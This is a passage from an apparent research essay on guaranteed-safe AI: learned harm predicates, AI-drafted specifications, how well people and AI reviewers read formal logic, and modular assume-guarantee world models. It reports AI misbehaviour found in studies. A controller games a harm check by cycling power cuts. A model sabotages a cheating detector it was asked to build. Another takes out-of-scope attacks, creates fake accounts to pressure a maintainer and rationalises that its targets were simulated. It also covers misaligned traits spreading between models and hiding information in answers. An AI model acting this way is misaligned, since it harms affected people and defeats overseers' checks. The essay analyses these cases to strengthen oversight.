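A proof can bound the first term on the right, relative to the world model. The second term depends on how *N* generalizes to the situations this controller brings about. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, the developers would need about 30,000 independent situations from the controller's own runs with no misses. They could generate these in the world model, since both networks stay fixed once training ends. But somebody has to judge every situation and start again whenever the controller changes.

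Training may also lead the controller to exploit the network's mistakes. Suppose that nearly all the power cuts labeled as harmful lasted more than an hour, so *N* learned to judge harm by the length of the current cut. A controller that has to save money could cut off a district for 55 minutes, restore power for five and cut it off again. *N* would output "not harmed" each time while the homes got steadily colder. The controller needs no concept of deception to find this plan, because training reinforces any behavior that saves money and passes the check.

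More labels of the same kind would not help, because a network that counts total hours without power in a day might fit them just as well and would reject the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same difficulty in learning what people want from data: most data sources don't determine a single answer, even with unlimited data. They suggest using several specifications, or a distribution over them. Requiring several networks to approve each plan would block the 55-minute cuts if just one had learned to count total hours. It would also block more harmless plans, and networks trained on the same labels could all have missed the pattern.

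The same paper requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, which is meant to reduce the pressure to exploit it. An AI that maximizes an open-ended reward always gains by raising it further, but a controller that has met its limit gains nothing by raising *N*'s confidence that nobody is harmed. This is an advantage over training directly on a learned reward, but the pressure remains in the grid example because the controller is still looking for the cheapest plan that passes.

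Few developers could pay people to judge tens of thousands of situations for every term they want to learn. The obvious substitute is to have the drafting AI label the situations. *N* would then learn that AI's idea of harm, and any peculiarities in that idea would be encoded in numbers that nobody can interpret.

### Evidence that values can spread

Two findings from 2025 suggest that a model's values can shift, or pass to another model, in ways its developers don't expect.

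Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The flaws in the code were the same, so the model had apparently learned from the intent behind them. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, and their January 2026 version in *Nature* reports rates of up to 50 percent in some models.

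This experiment is quite different from specification drafting. The team chose the harmful training data deliberately, and a reviewer could easily reject a specification that called for enslaving humans. The result shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that those effects would be subtle enough to pass review.

A later experiment comes closer because it had a model help build a safety check, which is similar to drafting a specification. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and other misbehavior rose at the same time. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it quietly tried to weaken the tool in 12 percent of runs.

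Training an AI to draft specifications could also resemble the training MacDiarmid's team studied, in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. A developer who rewards an AI whenever a verifier accepts its work also rewards it for empty specifications, which are the easiest to satisfy. Learning to write them is a form of the same cheating. MacDiarmid's team found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misbehavior, although the model kept cheating. Such an instruction might protect a drafting AI's values, but the developer would still have to find the empty specifications.

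Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass a trait to another model through data it writes, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one model a trait, such as a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the filtered lists. The share of the second model's answers that named the owl as its favorite animal rose from 12 percent to more than 60 percent. When the first model was misaligned, the second gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time. The trait transferred only when both models had started from the same or a closely matched base model. Showing the second model the lists in its instructions, without training on them, did not transfer the trait.

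A finished specification is therefore unlikely to pass on the drafting AI's values, since a verifier only computes with it. Labels for a learned predicate are more likely to do so. If developers adapt *N* from the same base model as the drafting AI and train it on that AI's labels, they recreate the conditions of the experiment, and inspecting the labels might reveal nothing. The gatekeeper workflow adapts all its components from copies of a frontier model, so they would normally share a base model. Using a different base model for *N* would be an easy precaution.

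### Knowing what is harmful and doing it anyway

The case against inheritance is that an AI can accurately describe which outcomes people would find unacceptable without being disposed to follow human norms itself, much as a fraudster can pass an exam in business ethics. On this view, a drafting AI's knowledge matters far more than its character.

There is good recent evidence that the two can differ. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Nobody was harmed, but in the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model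 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation. The model often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

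This partly supports the case against inheritance. The model that attacked still knew the attack was harmful, and it said so when asked directly. A developer could therefore give a finished specification to a fresh copy of the model and ask who might get hurt under each clause. The copy may still miss what the drafting AI missed, since AI reviewers tend to share errors.

But an agent drafting a large specification would work toward a goal for hours or days, making many small decisions along the way. This is closer to the setting in which Mythos 5 misbehaved than answering a direct question is. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently convinced itself, with invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. A drafting agent under pressure to produce something provable might similarly decide that a group of people falls outside the scope of the task. It might also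 record a plausible reason, and a reviewer who relied on the agent's explanations would be worse off than one who had none. The researchers give a similar warning about monitoring.

Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor test of how it will write a specification. An agent that behaves badly in a hacking test might still write a decent definition of harm.

None of these experiments had a model write a specification, and there seems to be no published test of whether a model's values affect the specifications it drafts. Researchers could run one with fairly few resources. They would give the same requests to a model with a deliberately altered trait, such as indifference to people in other countries, and to an unaltered copy. They could then compare whom each draft includes in *V*, which baseline it uses and what limit it sets, and run both drafts on the same cases. A second version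 could have the models draft as agents, with a reward for specifications that verify, to see whether that pressure makes a difference. Measuring how much the baseline and the limit vary among ordinary models would also be useful. Large variation would mean that the choice of drafting AI is itself a value judgment.

### Asking the people affected

Under these proposals, a specification's values would ideally come from the people it affects. ARIA's 2024 thesis describes a substantial risk that specifications may not reflect everyone they affect. The programme planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists to develop ways for diverse groups to set specifications and risk limits and decide whether to deploy a system. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann's goal is for specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

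Dalrymple has suggested separating the work on facts from the work on values. Forecasters would model which outcomes follow from which actions, while a broader group of stakeholders would say how good or bad each outcome is for them. For a power grid, for example, engineers would predict how many hours of power cuts each district would suffer under a given plan, and residents would rate the results. The drafting AI would then need far less judgment, because it would only encode people's ratings.

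Someone still has to combine ratings that conflict. ARIA's theses mention bargaining solutions, which are formulas for a fair compromise. A standard one, due to John Nash, multiplies what each party gains compared with having no deal and picks the option with the highest product. Suppose two districts would share 12 hours of power cuts a year if they cooperated and have 10 hours each if they did not. Nash's rule then gives each district 6 hours. If the fallback without a deal were instead 14 hours for one district and 6 for the other, the rule would give them 10 and 2. The fallback, which is another baseline, accounts for the whole difference, so an AI that chooses it when drafting the specification largely determines the result.

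People also have time to rate only a few outcomes. In the gatekeeper workflow, an AI conducts the conversations with those affected, so it influences which outcomes they see, in what order, and how they are worded. Ammann wants tools that help people express goals that are tacit or only partly formed. Such tools would be valuable, but the less definite a person's view is, the more it may depend on how the AI asks. Comparing the answers that different interviewers get from similar groups would give some idea of how large this effect is.

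Dalrymple and colleagues point out that outsiders and regulators can audit and debate a concrete written specification, which they can't easily do with values that training has spread across a network. For example, a resident who objects to the diesel generators can ask to see the baseline. This advantage is much smaller if the disputed term is a learned predicate.

### Leaving the AI only one possible answer

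A superhuman AI that searches for solutions could also express its own aims by choosing among acceptable answers. If a million controllers meet a specification, choosing one conveys about 20 bits of information, and choosing a neural network with billions of parameters can convey far more. The AI could use that freedom to hide content in its answer or to favor a controller with side effects that nobody thought to forbid.

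Ammann has proposed closing this gap by requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the one right answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit per request. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, developers could settle for limiting the AI's remaining choice.

Engineers can make a solution unique by asking for the cheapest controller that meets the specification, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The proof then has to cover every other possible controller, which is much harder than showing that one controller is acceptable. Such a proof may be infeasible for a neural network running a power grid, but it may well be feasible for a timetable or a short program.

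davidad's comments explain why this strictness applies to the solver. A superhuman system should argue only that its plan satisfies the specification. Arguments about what the specification ought to require belong to the drafting stage, where the AI assistants should be no smarter than people and automated attackers should look for holes in the result. The 2026 plan no longer includes that limit on the assistants.

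A uniqueness proof can't constrain how an AI drafts a specification, because no formal standard makes one specification the only right one. The proof can even magnify the effect of a drafting choice. If the specification uses doing nothing as its baseline, and the cheapest response to a shortage is to cut off the hospital's district, then cutting it off may be the unique correct answer, and the AI couldn't give any other.

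## Human review of AI-written models and specifications

No proof can establish that a specification requires the right things, so in guaranteed-safe AI, people make that judgment by reviewing what the AI has drafted. How much protection their review gives depends on how well they understand formal text and how much of it they have time to read.

### What the proposals ask of reviewers

The 2024 gatekeeper workflow requires people to audit every change and limits the drafting AI to roughly human-level ability. To make the audits possible, Dalrymple called for a modeling language that people can understand and for tools that experts without mathematical training can use.

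The two rules support each other. If the drafter is about as capable as its reviewers, they have a fair chance of spotting its mistakes and following its reasons for doubtful choices. A much more capable drafter could write a model in which they would find no fault even if it were wrong.

In 2025, Ammann argued against fully automating world modeling, because it would expose developers to the AI's mistakes and possibly to deliberate scheming. She wanted narrow AI systems to assist human experts, who would ideally still be able to audit the whole model.

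Neither of the 2024 rules appears in Ammann's 2026 thesis, which describes a small team that steers and audits a much larger fleet of agents. Software would show the team edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and direct its attention to where it is most needed. It would also record where each choice came from, including lines of work that the agents abandoned. Ammann still expects people to audit specifications and assumptions carefully, and wants the rest of the work to stay clear enough for thorough review. However, the thesis no longer includes a promise that a person will look at every change.

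The limit on ability would be hard to restore, because the general-purpose agents ARIA now relies on become more capable with each release. A cautious team could keep drafting with an older model, but a company competing on speed would have little reason to.

Ammann also wants to store the models as structured objects that AI agents can query directly, instead of as text files. People would read text or diagrams that software generates from those objects. If the software left out a condition, every reviewer would miss it, so the software becomes part of the trusted base. Developers can at least test it, because they can define exactly what a correct display of an object contains.

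### How well people read formal specifications

In the thesis, Ammann expects specifications to include statements in temporal logic with probabilities added. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what happens over time. The grid rule G(fault → F shed) is a simple example without probabilities. Researchers often describe such formulas as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that made claims of this kind and found that none had tested them on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

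They then ran their own test, in which 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, each judged 30 sets of rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The rules limited how the blue team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. This is similar to reviewing a safety specification, where a single bad plan is enough to make the specification wrong. Participants saw the rules as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree.

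Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. Since half of the rule sets were valid, someone who approved all of them without reading would have scored about 50 percent. When the rules allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. The researchers suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there. Participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Many people preferred the English version, but it did not make them more accurate.

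None of the rule sets was longer than a paragraph. Siu told MIT News that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

Working through examples made little difference. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had 55 people judge ten rule sets each, this time with only two possible answers. Some participants had to trace three winning paths before approving a rule set, or one losing path before rejecting it. They were right 66 percent of the time, or 67 percent if software also told them whether their paths obeyed the rules. Participants who did not have to trace paths were right 62 percent of the time. The differences were not statistically significant, and guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

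Three winning paths are weak evidence that no losing path exists. A computer could have searched for a losing path, because this game has an exact definition of winning. On a real grid, a computer could search only for outcomes that someone has already defined as bad.

People make fewer mistakes when explaining what a single formula means than when writing one. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers with some experience of temporal logic. The students mistranslated 23 percent of formulas into English in one survey and 24 percent in another, and they got 47 percent wrong in both surveys when writing formulas. The researchers mistranslated 15 percent and wrote 28 percent incorrectly. This is an argument for letting AI write the formulas and people read them, but expert review is still a weak safeguard,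 because the researchers misread about one short formula in seven.

One common mistake was to read a rule about the first moment as if it applied at all times. Without its G, the grid rule becomes fault → F shed, which covers only a fault at the start. A reader who assumes it covers every fault could approve a controller that ignores all later ones. Greenman's team began the study after two of its members heard a roboticist explain temporal logic incorrectly in a talk and nobody else in the audience seemed to notice.

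Familiar words in a specification can also mislead reviewers. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and others in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formal specification referred to real things. A reader who sees a predicate named "Harmed" may likewise rely on the word's ordinary meaning and not check the definition.

Better tools can help people review specifications. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic successfully read and wrote temporal-logic queries about an AI agent's behavior, with an interactive system available while they answered. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that displays example behaviors for a formula, which helped even researchers trained in logic refine their formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built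 a tool that takes users through AI-generated candidate formulas step by step. It worked significantly better than showing people the formulas, and it helped them notice when none was right.

Reviewers in a GS AI project would also know their field and have more time to learn the notation than most of Siu's participants had. Siu and colleagues suggest countering the tendency to approve by asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is. They also suggest training reviewers to look for ways to break rules, as auditors do. These methods are sensible, but the researchers recommend testing them before claiming that the methods make specifications readable.

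### Translating a specification back into plain language

An AI can also translate a formal specification back into ordinary language, so that a person or another AI can compare it with the original request. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, does this with two language models. The first describes the specification without access to the request, and the second compares that description with the request. In one case, claimcheck detected that a specification removed the last element of a list when the request was to remove the first.

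Hiding the request matters because a model given the request may describe the specification's intended meaning instead of its actual meaning. When the researchers gave the first model the request, the share of wrong specifications that claimcheck caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the formal language.

Claimcheck scored between 88 and 93 percent on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. The score averages the share of correct specifications it accepted and the share of wrong ones it flagged. A single model that saw both texts and had similar guidance scored 4 to 6 points lower, mostly because it raised more false alarms. In Lean, however, claimcheck caught 88 percent of the wrong specifications, while the single model caught 96 percent. That makes the reduction in false alarms a bad trade for a safety review, where missing a fault is usually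 worse than investigating a false alarm. In a variant where the second model also saw the formal text, the strongest judge tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gained almost nothing from the translation.

Translating a formula back into English is a much weaker check when the same model does both steps. Suppose a model misinterprets fault → F shed as "whenever the grid signals a fault, the controller eventually sheds load". It will translate that sentence into the faulty formula, then translate the formula back into the same sentence. The two English versions match, but the specification doesn't cover any fault after the first moment. A different model might expose the error if it doesn't make the same one. Amster and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which one model did all the work, and translating back did worse than judging the two texts directly.

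*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds a step that turns the translation into a second formula and checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one step has changed the meaning. But equivalent formulas can both contain the same mistake. If the first formula for sorting requires only increasing order, an accurate translation will too, and the second formula will have the same omission. This limitation justifies the paper's additional check of whether one text follows from another.

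*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that round trips are not always a reliable test. It compares the texts clause by clause in both directions, which should reveal a clause missing from either text, but not a concern that the original request left out.

### AI reviewers and the mistakes they share

AI reviewers can read an entire model and reread it after every change. Their objections are especially valuable because they can often support them with a concrete case that people can check for themselves.

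A reviewer's approval is hard to check because developers need to know how often the reviewer is wrong, and measuring that requires a set of correct answers. *Pramana* (2026) argues that this leads to a regress, since getting better answers requires either solving the original problem or finding a stronger reviewer, whose accuracy must also be measured. Developers can avoid part of the regress by using AI reviewers to search for faults and giving little weight to a report that finds none.

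Several clean reports would be stronger evidence if the reviewers made independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

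effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar models could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, which would be expected less than once if they were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Kohli found 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, which is a reason to keep people on the panel. The test deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the models may make fewer mistakes on clearer questions.

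More recent models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the votes of six frontier models provided only as much evidence as 1.9 independent votes. Adding five models with downloadable weights raised this to 3.8, because the two groups' mistakes overlapped less. But a more varied panel's majority vote was not always more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

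Language models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both missed a question on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is more relevant to world models because it concerns forecasts. It found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If an AI drafting a grid model made a false assumption about how solar panels behave, AI reviewers might well make the same one.

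Voting can also reject a correct minority view. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent. At least one model was right on 98 percent, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since 15 models were answering multiple-choice questions. This suggests investigating any well-supported objection to a specification, even if most reviewers approve it, although people would then have more false alarms to examine.

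### How much people would have to read

If AI approval isn't enough, people have to read the model themselves. The following estimate for a national power grid rests on five assumptions:

- The world model and specification have 100,000 lines. For comparison, the proofs about Signal's main library rely on about 26,000 trusted lines.
- Each line takes five minutes to review. Greenman and colleagues' students worked at about this speed, taking a median of 93 minutes, including pauses, to answer 19 short questions about temporal logic.
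- A reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day.
- A reviewer works 220 days a year.
- One person reads each line.

The first complete reading would take about 8,300 hours, or 6.3 years of one person's work. Ten reviewers could finish in less than eight months, which seems affordable for a national grid. In another round of Greenman's study, students answered 19 questions in a 25-minute session. At that speed, one person could finish the reading in about 1.7 years. But the students misread nearly a quarter of the formulas in both rounds, so it would be sensible to have a second person read every line, which would double the work.

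The time per line is the least certain assumption. Reviewers could check a table of equipment ratings much faster, while one line that depends on dozens of definitions could take an hour.

Keeping up with changes would be much harder. At five minutes per line, one reviewer can read 72 lines a day. Ammann's thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line software toolkit without help. If agents changed that many lines of the grid model every day, reading the changes would require about 220 reviewers, or about 60 at the faster speed.

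A team of ten that kept the 2024 rule would therefore have to limit the agents to 720 changed lines a day. Splitting the model into modules could reduce how much reviewers reread, and automatic tests for triviality could reject some drafts before anyone reads them. But unless reviewers have much less to read, a small team cannot both audit every change and let the agents work at full speed.

### What sampling can assure

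A team that cannot read the whole model can review a random sample of its lines. Suppose reviewers choose 3,000 of the 100,000 lines at random, spend 250 hours on them and find no mistakes. If they would have noticed any mistake in those lines, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 line in 1,000 is wrong, which still allows about 100 wrong lines in the whole model. If they notice only half of the mistakes in the lines they read, the limit rises to about 200.

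The chance that the sample includes a mistake depends heavily on how many there are:

| Wrong lines in the model | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |

Sampling is a good way to estimate the average quality of a draft, but a safety guarantee can fail because of one wrong line, such as the line giving the frequency at which solar panels disconnect. To have a 95 percent chance of reading that line, reviewers would have to read 95 percent of the model. If the draft has no line about disconnection, no sample of its lines can include the error.

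Because a drafting AI can't predict a truly random sample, sampling is useful for catching self-serving errors if there are many of them. If an AI slanted 100 definitions, the sample would probably include at least one, and a single confirmed case would be reason to distrust the rest of the AI's work. If it slanted only one, there would be a 97 percent chance that the sample missed it.

The tools in Ammann's plan would instead direct reviewers to the lines that seem to matter most. This could work much better than random reading, since some lines matter far more than others. But finding no errors would no longer support the estimate of 1 wrong line in 1,000, because that estimate requires a random sample. A tool built on the same kind of model as the drafting AI might also direct reviewers away from the mistakes that both systems miss.

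Reviewers could test such a tool by spending part of their time on a random sample of lines. If they keep finding serious mistakes in lines the tool ranked as unimportant, they should stop relying on its rankings. Developers could also plant known mistakes in drafts and count how many the reviewers find. This would measure how often people approve faulty text, and it might discourage them from approving too readily. But planted mistakes only represent the kinds of error somebody has already thought of, so reviewers may be worse at finding other kinds.

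## Building world models from modules that can be audited separately

A small team can't reread a 100,000-line world model whenever part of it changes, but it might not have to if the model is built from modules. Each module is a small model of one subject, such as how a disease spreads or how a grid's frequency responds when a power station fails. Its interface lists the quantities it exchanges with other modules and what it assumes and guarantees about them. Epidemiologists can then audit the disease module while engineers audit the grid module, and a formal rule combines the guarantees.

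Modules could also make the proofs feasible. Ammann's 2026 thesis notes that the effort of proving things about a system has historically scaled poorly with the system's size. Two modules with 1,000 possible states each can have a million combined states, and ten can have 10³⁰. A verifier that checks the ten modules separately has only 10,000 states to consider, plus the interfaces.

### The assume-guarantee rule

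The computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated the method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, in 1985. An assume-guarantee contract states what a module promises, provided its surroundings meet stated assumptions. If module 1 delivers *G* whenever *A* holds, and module 2 delivers *P* whenever *G* holds, then the pair delivers *P* whenever *A* holds. In symbols, with ∥ for two modules running together:

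⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*G*⟩ and ⟨*G*⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*P*⟩, therefore ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⟨*P*⟩

Nobody has to examine the two modules together. The people who audit module 2 need to know only *G*, however complicated module 1 is.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis calls for models that work across subjects, and gives the example of a lockdown that changes the pattern of demand on a power grid. With invented numbers, the contracts might be:

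| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | The government follows its published lockdown plan | At most 60 percent of workplaces close |
| Demand | At most 60 percent of workplaces close | National demand stays between 15 and 45 gigawatts |
| Grid | National demand stays between 15 and 45 gigawatts | The frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz |

Applying the rule twice shows that the frequency stays in its band as long as the government follows its plan. The lower limit on demand matters because operators run fewer large spinning machines when demand is low, so the frequency changes faster after a failure.

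Suppose the epidemiologists revise their module and now expect up to 80 percent of workplaces to close. Their guarantee no longer implies the demand module's assumption, so the combined proof fails at that point. The demand experts have to extend their module to cover the extra closures. If they find that demand would still stay above 15 gigawatts, the grid engineers don't have to recheck anything.

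In practice, each module's guarantee would hold only with some probability, and the risks of failure can add up along the chain. If a chain of 50 modules had to keep its total risk to 1 in 10,000, each module could have an average risk of only 1 in 500,000.

### A link that neither interface mentions

The three modules could all pass their audits and still give a false guarantee. The epidemic also sickens the crews who repair power lines, but the grid module uses constant repair times from years when nearly all the crews were at work. An epidemiologist would find nothing wrong with the epidemic module, which was never meant to track power workers, and a grid engineer would recognize the repair times as normal. At the peak of the epidemic, a line fails and no crew is available to fix it, so the failure of a second line causes a blackout.

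The rule correctly checked that each stated guarantee implied the next stated assumption, but nobody had stated an assumption about crews. Once somebody notices the omission, the repair is simple. The epidemic module needs another output, the share of workers who are ill, and the grid module needs another assumption, that enough crews are available.

Software can find some missing assumptions. In 2003, Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu published a method for learning what a module needs from its surroundings. The software proposes an assumption, and a verifier checks whether the module meets its guarantee under that assumption and whether the surroundings satisfy it. The software uses any counterexample to revise the assumption. Applied to the grid module, such a method might show that repairs must finish within four hours, which would prompt an engineer to ask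 what could delay them.

But the software can report this only if repair time is a variable in the module. If the drafting AI writes repair time as a fixed number, there is no assumption for the software to find. Reviewers could require the AI to turn such constants into variables wherever possible and to justify any that stay fixed. This would lengthen the interfaces that people have to read.

### When modules rely on each other

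The basic rule works in one direction, from module 1 to module 2. Many real systems contain loops, and reasoning in a circle can prove things that are false. For example, most large power stations need electricity from the grid to start up. After a total blackout, both of these contracts are true:

- The station eventually generates power, provided the grid eventually supplies it with electricity.
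- The grid eventually supplies electricity, provided the station eventually generates power.

Both sides can wait forever without breaking either contract, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the two contracts that the lights come back on. Engineers solve the problem by equipping some stations with batteries or diesel generators, so that at least one can start without the grid.

Circular reasoning is sound if each guarantee assumes the other has held only up to now and covers the next time step. Suppose that if the frequency has been in its band up to now, the station stays connected for the next second, and that if the station has been connected up to now, the frequency stays in its band for the next second. If the station is connected and the frequency is in its band at the start, both are still true after one second, therefore after two, and so on.

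Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, build this condition into their contracts. A module has a state *s*, receives an input *i* and produces an output. Let φ mean that the state is safe, α that the input meets the module's assumption, and γ that the output meets its guarantee. The module has to satisfy two conditions:

φ(*s*) and α(*i*) together imply φ(next state)

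φ(*s*) implies γ(output)

Each module's output depends only on its current state, so if all the modules start in safe states, their outputs meet their guarantees whatever the inputs are. A separate check covers the wiring, meaning which outputs feed which inputs. This check requires the modules' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, to imply every module's own assumption. The inputs are then acceptable too, so the next states are safe and the same argument applies at every later step. The rule applies to guarantees that something bad never happens, but not to guarantees such as "the station eventually starts".

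### Languages for combining models

Before anyone can apply such a rule to the lockdown example, the modules need a common language that defines exactly what a connection between them means. An epidemic model may count infections day by day, while a grid model uses equations for what happens within a second.

The UK programme is relying on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things relate and combine. ARIA lists more than 20 theory projects, including work by David Jaz Myers on combining systems and by Matteo Capucci on specification languages. Other projects study diagrams of probabilistic processes, or Petri nets, which describe how tokens such as goods or messages move between places. Together, the teams aim to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages. Ammann compares this ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL databases.

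CatColab, a tool from the Topos Institute, lets people build formal conceptual models together online. It could help experts from different fields agree on which quantities their models share, but a shared diagram still has to be turned into a detailed model before a verifier can prove much about a grid.

The 2024 thesis lists a question from the programme's first workshop: could safety proofs for components yield a safety proof for the whole system? The paper by Capucci and Myers gives a partial answer, including for stability, meaning that a disturbed system settles down again. The standard way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a number *V* that measures how far the system is from rest, somewhat like the energy of a swinging pendulum. For a module with outside disturbances, the proof must show that *V* falls whenever it is large compared with the disturbance.

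Consider two neighboring regions of a grid. Alone, each would settle down, but a disturbance in one also pushes on the other with strength *c*:

rate of change of *V*₁ ≤ −*V*₁ + *c* × *V*₂

rate of change of *V*₂ ≤ −*V*₂ + *c* × *V*₁

Adding the two lines shows that the total falls at a rate of at least (1 − *c*) times its size. With *c* at 0.5 and time in minutes, the total disturbance at least halves every 1.4 minutes. With *c* at 1.2, the sum no longer guarantees a decline, and the total could grow by about a fifth each minute even though both regions passed their separate stability audits.

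Capucci and Myers call the amount of stability that a connection uses up its slack. Slacks add up when connections are combined, and the total has to stay small enough for the proof to hold. In the simple case above, two connections that each use up 0.4 are acceptable, but a third would bring the total to 1.2 and the proof would fail. Checking the total catches harm that builds up from several connections that each look mild, which checking them one at a time would miss.

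Capucci and Myers also prove that guarantees carry over from a simplified module to a detailed one if the detailed module's behavior maps correctly onto the simplified module's. Engineers could therefore swap in a more detailed model of a region without redoing the proof for the whole grid. Capucci and Myers leave implementation to future work, along with the extension to richer specifications of how a system behaves over time, which a grid would need.

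### Models assembled from small AI-written programs

AI researchers have already built modular world models, though without contracts. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write hundreds of small Python programs from less than a minute of recorded play in an Atari game. Each program describes one regularity, such as the player dying when it touches a skull. Training then gives each program a weight, and the system drops those whose weights are too low.

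The resulting modular model of the game Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder, which writes the whole model as one program, produced fewer than 100 lines, and its model let the player fly around the map. On 1,000 random frames, the modular model predicted every object in the next frame correctly 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the single program. The modular model also worked on a rearranged version of the game with new ladders and more enemies, a kind of generalization that modules should make easier.

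The small programs are easy to read, but approving each one is not enough to approve the whole model. The system raises each program's predicted probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose one program gives the player a 90 percent chance of surviving and another gives 20 percent. With equal weights of 1, the combined model gives 69 percent. If training doubles the second program's weight, it gives 36 percent. Neither figure appears in the programs, so an auditor would also have to review the weights and test the combined model.

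The method also assumes that, given everything observed so far, the features of the next frame are independent of each other. On a power grid, this could be dangerous. If two gas power stations each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing today, a model that treats the failures as independent puts the chance of losing both at 1 in a million. If both stations depend on the same pipeline, the real chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

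*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) moved closer to modules with interfaces. Its system, OneLife, learned from a single run through a survival game with random events. It writes laws that each have a precondition, which determines when the law applies, and an effect on a few named quantities. A law about zombies, for example, doesn't affect the contents of the player's bag. OneLife beat PoE-World's way of combining programs on 16 of 23 test scenarios.

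OneLife's accuracy was still low. Given the true next state and six to ten altered versions that broke the game's rules, it ranked the true one first only 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent for PoE-World's method and 8.5 percent for guessing. On a coarser test, it picked the better of two plans in all three cases tested. OneLife keeps PoE-World's independence assumption, and laws that contradict each other can both stay in the model and affect its predictions.

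*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues for going back to a single program. In an Atari game, movement, collisions and enemies often affect the same spot at the same moment, and the result depends on which rule takes effect first. A language model therefore writes one program with an explicit order of priority among its rules. In Montezuma's Revenge, the system predicted the player's exact position eight frames after a chosen action 48.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for PoE-World.

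The setup explains part of the gap. Mind-Studio also received a file describing the game, including where the walls are, and the researchers tested PoE-World's predictions with their own planner because PoE-World's was too slow. PoE-World predicted better on random play in another game, Alien. Still, the point about priorities also applies to safety models. If a grid model has one rule that disconnects an overloaded cable and another that reroutes power through it, the order of the rules may determine whether there is a blackout. Somebody has to audit that order separately because it isn't part of either rule.

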